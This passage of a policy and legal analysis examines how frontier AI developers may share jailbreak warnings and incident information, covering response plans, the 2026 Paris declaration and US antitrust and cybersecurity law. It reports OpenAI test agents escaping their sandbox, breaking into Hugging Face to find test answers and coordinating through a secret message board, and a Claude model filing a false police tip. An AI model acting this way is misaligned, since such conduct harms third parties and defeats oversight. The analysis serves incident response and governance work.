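Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude on 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the results were published. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using its programming tool, Claude Code, while testing GPT-5, and treated this as a breach of its terms. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety-related prompts.

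OpenAI called such comparisons industry standard and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces both companies' statements, including Anthropic's promise that OpenAI would keep access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". The joint exercise doesn't confirm that Anthropic kept this promise, since the testing ended weeks before Anthropic withdrew access. None of the accounts describes OpenAI using such access afterwards. The exception would also be hard to police, because "benchmarking" could include a coding comparison, and a developer can use a rival model's answers to safety tests to adjust its own product.

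The two companies later discussed a legally binding contract for a second round of tests. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary in Chinese, the contract would have excluded unreleased models, so the tests would have come too late to influence a launch. The proposed ban on keeping each other's data would presumably protect both companies from distillation. But if it covered transcripts, testers couldn't rescore them after discovering a fault in the scoring program.

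The proposal's outcome is unclear. Mint reported in September 2026 that the companies were still negotiating, but its source, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, has a past-tense headline, and the Chinese summary places the lawyers' discussions earlier in the year. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies dropped the deal after it had reached the contract stage, but that claim comes from an investor news site and needs confirmation. None of the reports describes a completed second round.

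### How far the three uses extend

#### Ranking and testing rivals

A company may reasonably compare its score on a shared test with a competitor's to learn whether its own safeguard is unusually weak. Using the comparison to sell its products is a different purpose. Safety scores already matter to companies' reputations, and outsiders publish their own rankings. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment and moved Meta from sixth place to fourth overall.

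Ranking models by how they respond to shared prompts would be particularly unfair, because a company shares jailbreaks that work on its own model. Suppose Company A shares only the 200 prompts that succeeded. Its own model refused none of them at the time, while Company B's refused 40%. This difference doesn't show which model resists attacks better in general. If companies used such scores against each other, the companies that shared the most would look the least safe, and they would soon share less.

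Vulnerability assessments cover only a company's own systems, so Company B would have to rely on the evaluations use to test a rival's product. It would still need access to that product, and the rival's terms might forbid the test, or its filters might block the prompts or close the account. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could test each other's models properly only because each relaxed some filters for the other. Companies also consent to other forms of outside testing. For example, the Future of Life Institute lists Microsoft's red team among the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.

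Company B usually has a simpler option if Company C is an FMF member, because Company C can receive the prompts through the FMF and test its own model, which the vulnerability use plainly allows. To properly warn a developer outside the FMF, Company B would need Company A's permission, because sending the prompts would be onward sharing.

#### Publishing results

Researchers normally publish, and the safety research use would be rather narrow if nobody outside the FMF could read the results. But none of the nine descriptions mentions publication. Publishing the working prompts would share them onward with everyone, including attackers. Describing the technique might be almost as dangerous, since a competent attacker could rebuild the prompts from the description. A finding that models trained in a certain way resist a broad class of attacks would usually reveal much less.

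Even a score can reveal confidential information. Suppose a paper reports that a new method stopped 97% of attacks from "a recently shared jailbreak family", and only one developer had a publicly known problem that month. Readers could guess who contributed the family. Company B could combine several families before reporting the result and let the contributors read the draft. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged their results before publishing them, partly to catch misunderstandings. Their reports included many test conversations but left out some dangerous details.

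SecureBio publishes the structure of the BioTIER benchmark and the models' scores, but gives the prompts only to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers who request them. The FMF could release its dual-use datasets in a similar way, so that outsiders could examine the method without being able to download the attacks.

#### Giving material to outside evaluators

Even if the "independent" evaluations in the safety research row include those by outsiders, a company can enable one without sharing anything it received. It can give the evaluators access to its model and let them use their own prompts. The research use could also support general advice on designing such tests.

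Company A needs assurance that an evaluator who works for Company B in March won't use Company A's prompts to test Company C's models in April. An evaluator with several clients might do this with good intentions. Developers' agreements with evaluators mostly protect other interests. Deleting the evaluators' inputs protects their prompts from the developer, and the developer's right to review a paper before publication protects its own secrets.

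European rules could increase the pressure to share. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI should give independent evaluators adequate information, such as test sets. A benchmark that Company B built from Company A's prompts is a test set. Company B could hand over its other tests and only the scores from this one, but the evaluators couldn't reproduce those scores and would have to trust them.

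The safest reading is that Company B may give shared prompts to an outside evaluator only if Company A agrees. This would still allow useful testing, since a contributor that wants a jailbreak fixed has good reason to let a competent tester see it. Company A could approve certain evaluators when it first sends the record, so Company B wouldn't have to ask in the last weeks before a release.

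## Preparing countermeasures and internal rules in advance

Some attacks will get through however well a company trains and tests its model. Two covered uses let recipients prepare for this. They may use a shared warning to plan what staff will do in a particular emergency (incident response) and to change the rules staff follow every day (safety guidance).

### What a prepared countermeasure contains

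The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies with written plans, rehearsed procedures and existing outside contacts respond better than companies that improvise. The permitted use for incident response covers only "threat-specific" procedures, so a general crisis manual doesn't qualify. A usable plan specifies the threat, the trigger, the action, the person with authority to take it and the condition for ending it.

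The plan below is one that Company B might write after Company A's warning about the repair-report jailbreak. The thresholds are invented.

| Part | Company B's plan |
|---|---|
| Threat | Accounts use the repair-report jailbreak to get a complete attack program from the coding assistant |
| Trigger | Within an hour, the filter blocks repair-report prompts from five accounts with the shared payment pattern, or a reviewer finds one complete attack program in an answer |
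| Action | Suspend the accounts, save their logs and switch the filter to its strict setting. If another program gets out, turn off coding help for accounts less than 30 days old |
| Authority | The security engineer on call, who doesn't need the product team's approval. A named deputy takes over if the engineer doesn't reply within 15 minutes |
| Notice | Tell Company A how many accounts matched and whether the prompts had changed. Ask the legal team whether Company B must also notify an authority or an affected company |
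| End | No new matches for 72 hours, and 100 newly written variants of the jailbreak all fail. The head of security signs off |

The trigger combines two signals because the payment pattern alone matched about 10,000 innocent accounts in the earlier example. The plan leaves out Company A's note about its unreleased model because the engineer on call doesn't need it to suspend an account.

The ending condition protects customers, because a strict filter blocks more harmless requests and staff may forget to relax it. But 100 failed variants don't prove that the jailbreak has stopped working. If each variant had a 3% chance of working, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 100 would fail. Waiting 72 hours adds some evidence from real attackers, who may write better variants than Company B does.

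For the notice, Company B could borrow from the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in January 2025. The agency asks AI developers to tell it and its industry partners about malicious activity, suspicious behaviour and vulnerabilities before an incident occurs. During an incident, it asks them to describe what happened, how they detected it, which systems are affected and how they have responded. Developers can mark how far recipients may pass the information on, but the marking does not restrict how recipients use it.

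The playbook is voluntary and predates the incidents of 2026. Its current standing is unclear, so a company should confirm the agency's contact details before copying them into a plan.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off. The models were running as agents, which can use software tools and carry out long tasks without supervision. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

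Other developers learned about this in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What emerged | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's public blog |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Direct contact between the two companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models had done it | OpenAI's public post |
| 28 July | The agents had reached the internet through a flaw in a program called Artifactory | Update to that post |
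| 5 August | The agents had coordinated through a secret message board | OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | Detailed causes, missed warnings and planned changes | OpenAI's technical report, and a separate analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research |

These channels were either public or between OpenAI and the victim. OpenAI's July post mentioned neither the FMF nor a private notice to other developers (OpenAI, 2026). FMF members may have received a warning through its confidential channel, but nothing in these disclosures suggests that they did. Three days after the post, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details. OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone", which came out 36 days after the first post.

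#### What a private channel could have added

OpenAI's first post described the faulty program, Artifactory, only as third-party software that stored and passed on software packages. Another developer that used Artifactory in the same way had to wait a week for OpenAI to name it in the post. OpenAI had reported the flaw to the vendor and had good reason not to name the program publicly before a fix was ready, since doing so could have helped attackers. A confidential warning to the other five FMF members would have carried less risk and let them restrict their own copies at once.

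The FMF channel would have been less useful to Hugging Face, which isn't a member. CRN's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* reports that Hugging Face had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence: OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had been able to send that name to every frontier developer on 16 July, OpenAI might have recognised it up to four days earlier.

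Response plans therefore need contacts outside the FMF and permission to share information with them. Company B can tell a victim what it found in its own logs, but passing on Company A's record would be onward sharing, which needs Company A's permission. It makes sense to ask for that permission when the warning arrives, because the people who could give it may be asleep when Company B starts the plan.

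Victims may also need access to models. The Record reports that safeguards blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack with AI, so its staff used an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenAI gave the company less restricted access only afterwards. A developer could approve likely victims and security firms for such access in advance.

#### Where OpenAI's own response failed

The main problem was that OpenAI didn't act on what it already knew, and better sharing between companies would not have solved that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and several other signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The FMF warns in its brief that information may not reach anyone who can use it if a company hasn't clearly designated someone to receive it or act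 on it. A competitor's alert could go astray in the same way as one from the company's own software.

OpenAI also restored a system too early. Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July after sustained activity by the agents. During the recovery, staff noticed something unusual and opened a security incident. They brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July, after closing one of the routes the agents had used to gain control. Less than two days later, the agents had found another way to the internet. Restored service is a poor condition for ending a response, and OpenAI needed to show that the agents could no longer reach the internet.

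Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took under 13 hours to gain administrator access across several groups of machines. A plan that requires a committee to meet the next morning would be too slow.

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to stop a test automatically when nobody answers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, though staff would still have needed to act on the page.

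#### What other developers did next

Other AI companies disclosed troubling incidents of their own after July, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Anthropic reported that on 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Staff had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website's operators marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic said it was changing the model's training.

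OpenAI's disclosure may well have led other companies to check their logs and find such cases, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and the Philadelphia incident took place three days before OpenAI's post. Outsiders also found some cases. In September, the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government about apparent hacking attempts on its national archive in May and June. Transluce thought the attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but didn't confidently attribute them to the company.

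### What counts as a safety and security incident

Developers may use shared information for incident response only in "safety and security incidents". A gang using a jailbreak to write malware is clearly one, but some emergencies are harder to classify.

Outages are a difficult case because staff may not know the cause for hours. Some come from ordinary technical faults, such as a failed disk, but agents attacking the system caused the Artifactory outage in July. Company B should be able to use a shared warning to check whether an outage is an attack. Once it has ruled out an attack, it has no reason to keep using the warning for the repair.

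A public-relations crisis may follow a real incident without itself being an incident. The FMF says the purpose of incident response is to contain and remediate, and it lists affected parties among those involved. Preparing a notice that tells customers which data an attacker took fits that description. If Company B instead prepares a statement that Company A's model has the same weakness, that isn't incident response, because it protects only Company B's reputation. OpenAI's posts about Hugging Face probably both informed defenders and answered critics, and it would be unreasonable to forbid a useful notice because it also makes the company look responsible.

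The hardest case is a model that acts outside its instructions. There may be no attacker or break-in. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that such behaviour doesn't always fit traditional safety or security categories, and that responding to it can require staff from several specialist teams. The false police tip is an even clearer example, because the model only filled in a form on a public website. The tip never reached the police, but it could have misled a murder investigation.

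A sensible reading would treat both events as safety incidents. If every incident needed an attacker, the word "safety" would add almost nothing to "security". The FMF's categories of covered information also include model autonomy as a capability of concern, and it would be odd to let members warn each other about autonomous models but not prepare for what those models might do. If a model books the wrong flight, that is probably a product fault rather than a safety incident, though the line between them will depend on how much harm the error could cause.

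### Turning a shared finding into company policy

Unlike a response plan, safety guidance doesn't need to concern one particular threat.

Suppose Company A reports that its agents left messages for each other in a storage system that several tests shared. Company B's security team first checks whether its own tests share storage. If they do, it might write this rule:

> Tests that run with reduced safeguards may not write to storage that other tests can read. The head of security may approve an exception for up to 30 days.

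The rule includes the lesson without mentioning Company A, its model or what the agents wrote, because auditors, customers and hundreds of employees may read the policy. The original record can stay with the few people who need it. Company B should still note privately which warning led to the rule, so that somebody can review the rule if Company A later corrects the finding.

A rule also needs an owner and a way to check compliance. In this case, an engineer could run a weekly search for tests that share storage. Without such a check, managers might believe the policy is working when nothing has changed in the test environment.

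OpenAI's changes after the break-in are an example of more detailed guidance, although they came from its own incident and not from a competitor's warning. The company is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour (AI behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) to its existing incident plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause work, notify affected parties and restore systems. An internal group of safety leaders advises OpenAI's management, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees safety practices.

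Guidance can also affect products. A rule that no coding model may launch until it resists a certain jailbreak directly concerns safety, so it fits this use even though it may delay a launch. Such a rule is more troublesome when several competitors adopt it together.

### When separate plans become a joint decision

After Company A warns that its unreleased model can write complete attack programs, Companies B and C might each test their next models, find the same ability and independently decide to postpone their launches. OpenAI also acted on its own evidence when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. ABC News reports that the delay followed safety concerns from OpenAI's researchers, and doesn't describe any agreement with a competitor.

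A company's decision to wait becomes joint when it depends on what a competitor has promised. If Company B tells Company C, "We'll wait if you will", it is proposing a deal, which goes beyond preparing for the same danger. None of the nine covered uses includes such a deal, whether or not competition law would allow it.

The companies may get close to an agreement without anyone making such an explicit offer. They could start with ordinary preparation, sharing a template for a response plan that leaves blank the score at which a company stops a release. If they fill in the same score at a meeting, they have set a common condition for launching. If they also tell each other when a model reaches that score, each learns something about the others' release dates. The change is easy to miss because the companies might have good safety reasons for every step.

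If Company B would have held its model back for just as long had Company C launched, its decision was probably independent. Company B can make this easier to show by recording its own test results, who made the decision and what would have to change before launch. It shouldn't write "resume when Company C does" as a condition for ending the pause, since a competitor's launch doesn't make Company B's model any safer.

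Companies can still exchange the facts they need. Company A can say that a jailbreak works, how severe it is and which fix stopped it. It rarely needs to say when its product will return to the market.

### The early-warning commitment in the Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris that included a commitment to early warning. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include FMF members Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon, Google or Meta. BetaKit reports that the declaration remains open to others and that the US and Chinese governments had not signed.

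The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but in the details they only recognise the value of sharing timely information, including "between AI companies", about serious cyber incidents, serious AI control incidents and signs that serious harm may follow. They also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. They have therefore not created an alert system, set a deadline for sending alerts or decided who would receive them.

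The signatories avoid some of the uncertainty in the FMF's wording by naming AI control incidents. An escape from a test environment like the one in July would clearly qualify, even if nobody was sure whether it was a safety or security failure. The false police tip might not qualify, because the declaration covers only serious incidents.

The companies also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. Covering internal use matters for response plans because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, not a product. But a shutdown mechanism still needs a rule for when to use it and someone with the authority to do so.

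The declaration is non-binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow up. The French safety group CeSIA also thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The declaration also doesn't limit how companies may use alerts they receive from each other. If OpenAI warned Mistral, which signed the declaration but doesn't belong to the FMF, the declaration wouldn't stop Mistral from using the warning to plan its next product. The two companies would need a separate contract to prevent that.

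## How competition and cybersecurity law shape the limits

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) compete with one another, so US competition (antitrust) law applies to what they tell each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on agreements between companies, forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, though courts read it as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts the sharing of some security information from antitrust law, but it covers only part of what FMF members share.

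### Why rivals put a purpose in the contract

A plaintiff in a Section 1 case has to prove there was an agreement, because a company acting alone doesn't violate the section. Courts then usually apply one of two standards, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

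Courts would normally apply the rule of reason to an exchange of jailbreaks. If the contract merely allowed members to "share information about models", a court would have to work out why competitors were discussing unreleased products. A purpose clause states why they are sharing information and prohibits the uses most likely to harm customers.

The clause could also serve as evidence for Companies B and C if both postpone a launch after Company A's warning and a plaintiff claims they agreed to do so. They could cite their own test results and the contract's ban on using the warning for product planning. The ban would be weak evidence if their product managers received the warning anyway.

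An agreement isn't lawful just because its stated purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. One antitrust expert polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 cited the case as a reason to doubt that agencies may count safety benefits as making up for lost competition. The covered uses are therefore easiest to defend when they don't reduce competition at all. For example, Company B can use a shared jailbreak to repair its filter and still compete just as hard.

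The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue the members, and private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses. Approval from one agency doesn't prevent the others from suing.

### How US law judges an exchange of information

Courts and agencies mainly ask whether an exchange makes it easier for competitors to raise prices, reduce output or compete less on quality. The answer depends partly on the type of information. Felstead gives future prices, product strategies, customer data and projected release dates as examples of competitively sensitive information, which can help rivals coordinate without a formal agreement.

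In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the court relied on allegations that the hotels had supplied current, non-public prices and occupancy figures, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations. In 2025, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) concludes that both rulings depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. AI developers that share jailbreaks also exchange current, non-public information, but a jailbreak doesn't indicate what a competitor should charge.

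Older information is usually safer to share because it reveals less about a company's next move. For years, the two federal agencies told health-care providers that they wouldn't normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023. FMF members could hardly have met the three-month condition, because attackers may abandon a network address within days. They have to rely instead on the type of information they share and on safeguards, such as an intermediary that removes commercial details, a short list of recipients and limits on use.

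In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew more general guidance, their 2000 guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which contained a "safety zone" for groups with no more than 20% of a market. Felstead doubts that the safety zone would have helped frontier developers.

#### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns and could make networks considerably more secure. According to Mondaq's summary, the statement concerned technical material such as indicators, threat signatures and defensive measures, rather than prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans.

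The agencies drew on advice that the Justice Department gave the Electric Power Research Institute in 2000. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange warnings about attacks and proposed banning discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. The department thought those bans would be enough if the companies kept to security matters. The FMF's nine covered uses follow the same idea in more detail.

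The 2014 statement applies well to sharing an attacker's IP address. It applies less well to sharing a warning about an unreleased model's capabilities, because the warning is technical but also concerns future product innovation. The statement also only describes how two agencies expect to enforce the law. Private plaintiffs can still sue, though a judge may find the statement persuasive.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

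The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress passed in December 2015, gave companies firmer protection. It allows them to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the government. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to identify or describe, for example, a weakness in a system or a method of getting past its security controls. A defensive measure, such as a filter rule, detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

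Companies may share this material only for a "cybersecurity purpose", meaning to protect an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or a weakness. The system can belong to someone else, so Company B may accept an indicator to protect its customers' servers, although the FMF allows it to use shared information for vulnerability assessment only on its own systems.

The Act also gives use limits some legal force. A company that receives an indicator or a defensive measure must comply with any lawful restriction the contributor places on its use or further sharing. If Company A sends Company B a list of addresses "for blocking attacks only", the Act, as well as the contract, requires Company B to use the list only for that purpose. The Act doesn't set a fine for breaking such a restriction.

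The antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange threat indicators, defensive measures and help with a threat for cybersecurity purposes. Another clause preserves the ban on price-fixing, market division and boycotts, and excludes exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists and information about future competitive planning. Congress combined a permitted purpose with a list of forbidden subjects, whereas the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has published only the permitted purposes.

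#### Whether the Act is in force in December 2026

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026. Congress originally set it to expire on 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). In September 2026, Congress extended it as part of a temporary spending bill. On 23 November, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a post on the small news site Bureaucracy Times, still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

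The House of Representatives has passed a longer extension. Section 1706 of its annual defence bill would keep the Act in force through 2035 and add a definition of artificial intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own defence bill by early November. Another obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

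If the Act lapses, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force. An indicator that Company A sends on 10 December would therefore stay exempt. If Congress does nothing, an indicator that Company A sends on 12 December will have no statutory exemption, and the company will have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement. The sharing would probably still be lawful, but Company A would have less legal support to cite in court.

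### Four items under the Act

The 2015 Act predates the current generation of AI models, and its definitions fit them unevenly. The verdicts below are inferences from its wording.

| Item | 2015 Act's antitrust exemption | Antitrust risk without the exemption | FMF category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address of someone trying to break into a model's servers | Covered | Low | Threat |
| Jailbreak | Covered if it endangers a computer system; otherwise doubtful | Low | Vulnerability |
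| Result showing that an unreleased model can help make a biological weapon | Not covered | Low to moderate, depending on what it reveals about the product | Capability of concern |
| Release date of the next model | Not covered | High | None |

An address used to break into servers is clearly the kind of information Congress meant the Act to cover. But the Act excludes conduct that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service or licence, so the address of a subscriber who merely resells his account may not qualify. The exclusion could also apply to some adversarial distillation, although campaigns that rely on fraudulent accounts do more than breach a consumer contract.

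The Act may cover some jailbreaks and not others. One that makes an AI agent hand over a customer's files plainly defeats a security control. There is also a good case for covering the repair-report jailbreak, because it produces programs for breaking into other people's computers, and the Act covers protecting those computers. The case is much weaker for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to culture a virus. Company A could argue that any jailbreak compromises the integrity of its system by making the model act against its developer's instructions. A sceptical judge could reply that the filter here protects people from disease, and that no computer or file is in danger.

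The Act does not plausibly cover the biological result. If Company A found that its unreleased model gives expert help with a dangerous virus, that would be among the most important things it could tell a competitor, but it would have to share the finding under ordinary antitrust law. It could reduce the antitrust risk by describing the dangerous ability and the test that revealed it, and leaving out the model's general scores, cost and launch schedule. Felstead notes that even access to a non-public model could let a competitor infer market-sensitive information.

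Model release dates are commercial plans, which the Act lists among its excluded subjects. The date for disclosing a software flaw is different. If Companies A and B use the same faulty program, both may need to repair it before either describes the flaw publicly. Agreeing on a disclosure date protects their systems and need not reveal when either company will launch its next model.

### The dispute over a new exemption

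#### Felstead's proposals and the Law Reform Institute's draft

Felstead concedes that most safety cooperation would probably survive an antitrust case. His argument for reform is that companies under commercial pressure may avoid useful cooperation if nobody will tell them in advance that it is lawful. He discusses several possible changes:

- **A broader research law.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the agencies, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. Felstead thinks it probably covers joint work on red-teaming methods and technical benchmarks. It excludes agreements to restrict output, and he suggests an exception for pauses that companies link to a demonstrated risk and adopt through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable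 process.
- **An exemption modelled on the 2015 Act.** Companies could exchange information about dangerous models as they now exchange information about cyberattacks.
- **New guidelines.** The agencies could replace the guidelines they withdrew in 2024 and describe which AI safety work they consider lawful.
- **Business review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The department may say that it doesn't intend to, that it does, or that it won't say.

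The Law Reform Institute drafted an exemption of the second kind in May 2025, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The provision that Felstead quotes would let companies exchange information or help "relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

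This draft would cover the biological result and the virus jailbreak, the main gaps in the 2015 Act. Felstead thinks it has considerable merit. But "relating to" is broad enough that a company could claim its release date relates to a risk because it plans to launch only when a safeguard is ready. The exemption would be safer if it included the 2015 Act's list of excluded subjects, which covers future competitive planning.

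A narrower proposal, by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, is probably the July 2026 bill on adversarial threats. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the proposal would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) also reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, though the headline, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, says only that they "sought" one. It isn't clear that the exemption is still in the bill.

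#### The replies

Current and former officials have mostly rejected an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning the largest companies would use it to keep out competitors. His predecessor Lina Khan argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI.

Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought current law could accommodate safety coordination and pointed to the 2014 statement. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety and security work.

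Smaller technology companies share some of Ferguson's concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse. Among the developers, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver.

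The two sides often address different conduct. Kanter's answer is convincing for sharing attackers' addresses and jailbreaks, where an exemption would mostly confirm what is already lawful. It doesn't remove the risk of a private suit or settle how much a company may reveal about an unreleased model. Ferguson's objection is strongest against a broad exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown of development.

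Clear guidance on technical warnings would solve most of the FMF's problem with much less harm to competition than an exemption. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance. They were answering a question about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, a much riskier subject than sharing jailbreaks, so their answers are only indirect evidence about the FMF's exchange. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room under existing law than the debate suggests.

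#### What the government has done since October 2026

By mid-November, the Justice Department didn't appear to have issued its own AI safety guidance. Companies can still request individual advice through business review letters, which the department relaunched on 8 July 2026. Less than a month later, it withdrew a letter it had issued to another company in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). Companies therefore can't count on a letter remaining in effect, though one can last for decades.

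New legislative proposals haven't settled the question either. In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government ask a judge to halt a model posing an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions independent evaluators and limits on state law, but not an antitrust exemption.

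### Agreements to slow development

None of the nine covered uses includes an agreement to slow development, and a safety exemption for information wouldn't necessarily protect one. The legal risk depends on how the companies come to slow down. Felstead applies antitrust law to four schemes that two AI governance researchers, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed in 2023:

| Scheme | How a company comes to pause | Antitrust risk |
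|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | It has promised its competitors to pause when any of their models fails a test | High, because a court may treat this as an output restriction |
| Shared auditor | It has promised an auditor to pause when any client's model fails | Considerable, although objective tests may help justify it |
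| Legal requirement | A law or regulation compels it | None, if it only does what the law requires |

In all four schemes, one company may learn that another's model is dangerous, but the competition law problem comes from the promise to stop work in response. A shared auditor doesn't remove this problem, because one company's failed test would still halt a competitor's work. OpenAI's Charter raises a similar issue by committing the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks that stopping alone could be a lawful unilateral choice, but that helping would probably require the other project's consent and so could create an agreement.

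On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They mainly allege that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the heads of the other three developers publicly supported him. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

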